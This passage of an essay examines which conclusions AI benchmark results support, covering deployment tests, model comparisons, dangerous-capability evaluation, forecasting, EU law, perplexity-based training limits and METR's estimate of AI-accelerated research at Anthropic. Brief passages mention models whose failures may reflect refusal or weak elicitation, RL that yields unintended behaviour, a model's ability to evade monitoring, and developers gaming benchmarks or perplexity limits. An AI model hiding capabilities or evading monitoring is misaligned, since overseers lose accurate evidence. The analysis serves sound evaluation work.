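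Rankings can fail too, and Koyejo says the ImageNet result shows that they can hold, not that they always will. Recht and colleagues changed only the sample, drawing a new and slightly harder one from the same task. The order may change if only some developers train their models on tasks like the test's, or if agents find ways to score without doing the work. Rankings also break down when a test becomes too easy, and Koyejo cites a finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. A developer who wants to rely on a ranking therefore needs evidence that it is stable under the changes that matter.

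### Sound results that do not combine

Most decisions rest on several studies, often by different organisations. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the conclusion people draw from the studies together can be unsound even when each study is sound.

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool built on that model. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always right. The tool also has to search for cases, which the first study didn't test. It may miss an important case without inventing anything, and the second study counted only invented citations. If this happens on a fifth of requests and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the final memos will be defective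 even though both studies are correct.

Reynolds's remedy for this kind of gap is to write down each study's system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. If the first study's conclusion differs from the second study's starting point on any of these, someone has to supply evidence to connect them, even if both studies use a phrase such as "legal tasks".

A second kind of failure can occur even when all five match. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another, on the same systems and requests, finds that reviewers catch 90% of defective drafts. If review never adds defects, the correct calculation for each system is

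P(final defect) = P(defective draft) × P(reviewer misses it, for that system's drafts)

and the last term may differ between systems. Reynolds's example is a strong system that mostly leaves out cases, which reviewers rarely notice, and a weak one that mostly invents them, which reviewers catch easily. With made-up numbers, the result could look like this:

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
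|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defects left in the final memos | 4 | 1 |
| Defects expected from a 90% catch rate | 1 | 4 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, so the 90% figure is accurate, but anyone who applied it to each system separately would choose the wrong system.

One could object that this adds nothing to Kane's account of validity, which already requires support for every assumption in an argument. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework has room for these assumptions, but replies that when Kane warns about the weakest link in a chain, he assumes the links are joined. When a developer runs the benchmark and a law firm studies the review, often nobody has checked whether the two findings connect. The point is more useful as a working procedure than as a new theory.

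### Buying or deploying a system

The surest way for buyers to avoid a faulty chain of inference from a benchmark is to test the whole arrangement on their own cases. Reynolds calls this replacement, and it means buyers no longer need the benchmark to predict the result.

In his worked example, which uses invented figures, an employment-law group wants a tool to draft memos on two kinds of request. It freezes the model, database, prompts and review procedure, and takes 200 recent files of each kind. Before anyone sees the tool's drafts, two lawyers list the cases each memo must cite. The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective, and no final memo contains a citation nobody can find. It also repeats the test with irrelevant cases added to the search results.

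| Request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Accept |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Reject |

Both kinds of request fall under employment law, so a single score for that field would have hidden the difference between them. Reynolds also distinguishes "unresolved" from "reject". Two defects in 200 is a low rate, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate is under 3%.

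Sellers of legal research tools have inferred how a whole product behaves from a property of one component. Reynolds describes how they advertised their tools as free of invented answers because the tools searched trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested the tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both gave invented answers on more than 17% of queries.

A buyer should also run some cases several times to see whether the same ones fail each time. If the failures vary, staff will have to check everything.

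A local test covers very little. In Reynolds's example, the result applies only to one kind of request, in one office, with one version of the tool, and the firm has to test again when the supplier updates the model. Capability scores are useful earlier, when a buyer has fifty models to choose from and can test only three. An ability profile might also suggest which cases to include in the local test. But if the buyer tests only one system, a good result doesn't confirm the benchmark that led the buyer to it, because a lower-scoring system might have done just as well.

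### Comparing models

For a fair comparison, the models need the same items, tools, budgets and number of attempts. Using the same items also makes the result more precise. Suppose two models score 78% and 73% on separate samples of 400 letters. The standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, so the gap could well be luck. If both models route the same 400 letters, they will be right about most of the same ones, and only the letters they disagree on matter. If the first model alone is right on 40 letters and the second alone on 20, the standard error is

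√(60 − 20²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points, and chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap.

Developers' own announcements often compare models under unequal conditions. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results for Llama 4. They also describe FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid to have created and had access to, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. Other developers had no such access, and readers of the results did not at first know about the arrangement, though this is not evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

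Even under equal conditions, a test is a poor basis for ranking models that score near its ceiling. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and such a small difference so close to the limit may depend on a few faulty questions.

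A ranking on one kind of test may also not hold on another that seems to measure the same thing. Reynolds cites a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes, then compared the models' behaviour on related tasks. The questionnaires did not rank the models correctly, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions, although the questionnaires had passed one of the usual checks by correlating with each other much as the theory of those attitudes predicts.

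The clinic should compare models on letters if it can. A general index is better when the models have taken different tests or the buyer doesn't yet know what the work will be, but it hides differences in the models' strengths.

### Ruling out a danger

Success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. If a model carries out a dangerous task once, it can do that task, even if it fails every later attempt. To conclude this, evaluators only need to check that the success was real, because a faulty scoring program can record a pass when the model didn't do the task. How often the model succeeds also matters, because it affects how much harm the model could do.

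A model may fail a task only because it refused or because elicitation was weak. Saying that it cannot do the task means claiming that every reasonable attempt would fail, including attempts by people with more time than the evaluators had and attempts using methods not yet invented. That claim becomes credible only after strong elicitation by people trying hard to make the model succeed.

Many evaluators run uplift tests instead of testing the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. These trials are closer to what people fear than a biology exam is, but small ones can miss a large effect. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 3 of 20 with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so the result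 is compatible with both no effect and an increase of 25 points. It would be accurate to report that the trial "found no significant uplift", but this would give little reassurance that the model doesn't help novices.

No set of tests can include every dangerous task, so the evaluator also needs an argument that covers the rest. The two main options are to show that the model fails at a step every route to the harm requires, or that it fails at tasks clearly easier than the dangerous one. Both arguments depend on knowing what a task demands, so the capability approach offers something here that a sample of tasks does not. But the evaluator can misjudge those demands. A model may find a route that avoids the "necessary" step, or may be better at the task that looks harder to people.

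Many developers' safety frameworks require this kind of judgment. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers specify beforehand which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Setting this threshold in advance makes it harder to change after seeing the results, but it doesn't make a model's failure on a test stronger evidence that the model is below the threshold.

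### Forecasting

Forecasters need a scale on which past results predicted later ones. Individual benchmarks rarely provide one for long. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, a gain of about 14 points a year. A straight line through those scores passes 100%, the maximum possible score, in 2024.

A scale that combines many benchmarks lasts longer, because new tests can replace those on which models reach the top scores. The simplest way to forecast from Epoch AI's capability scale is to extend the trend, a method Epoch AI calls naive. The main risk is that the trend changes, as it did around April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, extending the older trend for two years gives a gain of 0.70 points, while the newer rate gives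 1.38. By their conversion formula, the forecast time horizon would be too short by a factor of about 12.

A forecaster can reduce this risk by publishing predictions in advance, stating a range, and checking how earlier predictions from the same scale turned out. A harder problem is that a general scale can predict that models will improve without showing what they will be able to do. Someone who wants to know when a model could run the clinic's whole front desk needs a trend on similar tasks, and there may be too few past results to establish one. Task tests also stop being useful for forecasting once models score near the maximum.

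### The choice in European law

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches for different purposes. It regulates some systems as high-risk mainly because of their intended use, such as screening job applicants. As Branford and Kraft point out, it requires benchmarking of these systems' "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", which calls for evidence about a particular use.

A "general-purpose AI model", by contrast, is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the developer sells it. This definition is based on tasks rather than reasoning or intelligence, so a regulator can apply it without a theory of either. But it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how distinct they have to be, the problem Raji and colleagues raised about benchmarks meant to cover everything.

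Developers of general-purpose models have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", and a model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 calls for evaluating them with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Reuel gives this provision as an example of why the quality of benchmarks matters. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

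The definition is relative, so in principle a ranking could satisfy it. But the extra duties exist because some models could seriously harm the public, and the leading model of a weak generation might not be capable of that. The Act therefore relies on a comparison between models, though its purpose calls for something closer to a certificate of what each one can do. Koyejo explains that regulators find this hard to avoid because, unlike a company that can try a system before trusting its benchmark results, they often have to decide before anyone uses it, on evidence that developers have strong reasons to influence.

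The figure of 10²⁵ operations is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who gave this as a reason to prefer a different general measure that OpenAI had just proposed.

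### Perplexity as a common limit

Developers first train a language model to predict text, in the stage they call pretraining. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, and one that gave each 40% would have about 0.92.

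In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported OpenAI's perplexity figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his central proposal, which is that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

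Measuring perplexity is a very pure form of the capability approach. It involves no choice of tasks, no scoring by judges and no exam on which models can reach the top score. However, it does not directly measure what a model can do.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

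| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports other drawbacks Kaplan sees in how developers would respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. If only pretraining had a limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that departs from what people intend. He would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

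The table is strong evidence that loss alone can rank finished models wrongly, but it doesn't show that the capability score is unbiased. A summary page titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic built its index on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. If those benchmarks favour problems with checkable answers, on which reinforcement learning is good at improving performance, they will favour o3 over GPT-4.5.

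Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He used perplexity and release date to predict the scores on Epoch AI's public index of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, which it may not, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. A company under a limit would probably also work harder on other ways to improve its models.

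Two practical objections seem easier to answer. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the figure, but Ivanov's calculation corrected for such differences. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that OpenAI measured prediction of code, but Ivanov got much the same answer with code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

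Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that developers would keep finding better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. They still favour the proposal as one of several limits, with an outside body to apply it. This seems right if the choice is between an incomplete limit and none. Even so, perplexity is better suited to tracking one developer's progress than to deciding which finished model is more dangerous.

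### Judging that AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

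METR then made its own estimate, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal benchmark results, training computation, staff numbers and employee surveys. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

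A steeper line supports the conclusion that AI sped up the research only if the index reflects capability, the change is real, and AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it put AI's share at about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. The interviews and staffing data are evidence about the cause, which no benchmark could establish. METR limited its claim to "well-specified tasks" because most of the evidence concerned work with clear answers.

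Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but poor evidence about whether the true figure is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was accordingly cautious, agreeing that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

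In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting more direct measures, which may stay useful longer than an index. These are how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed | Commonest overreach |
|---|---|---|
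| This system does our job well enough | A sample of our own cases, run through the whole workflow, with an error bound and some repeated runs | Reading a benchmark score as the error rate to expect |
| Model A is better than model B for this work | The same relevant items, under equal conditions, with a gap larger than chance | Concluding that the winner is good enough |
| The model has a capability, such as reasoning | A definition, items that vary what they demand, checks for shortcuts, and success on new tasks that the definition predicts | Taking the benchmark's name as proof of what it measures |
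| The model can do something dangerous | One real success | Assuming that it can do so reliably |
| The model cannot do something dangerous | Failure despite strong elicitation, and an argument that covers untested tasks | Treating "we did not see it" as "it cannot" |
| Models will reach a given level by a given date | A scale whose trend has predicted later results, and a range for the forecast | Extending the trend to work the scale does not cover |
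| AI has doubled the pace of AI research | A faster rise that survives other analyses, and separate evidence about its cause | Treating a steeper line as proof of the cause |
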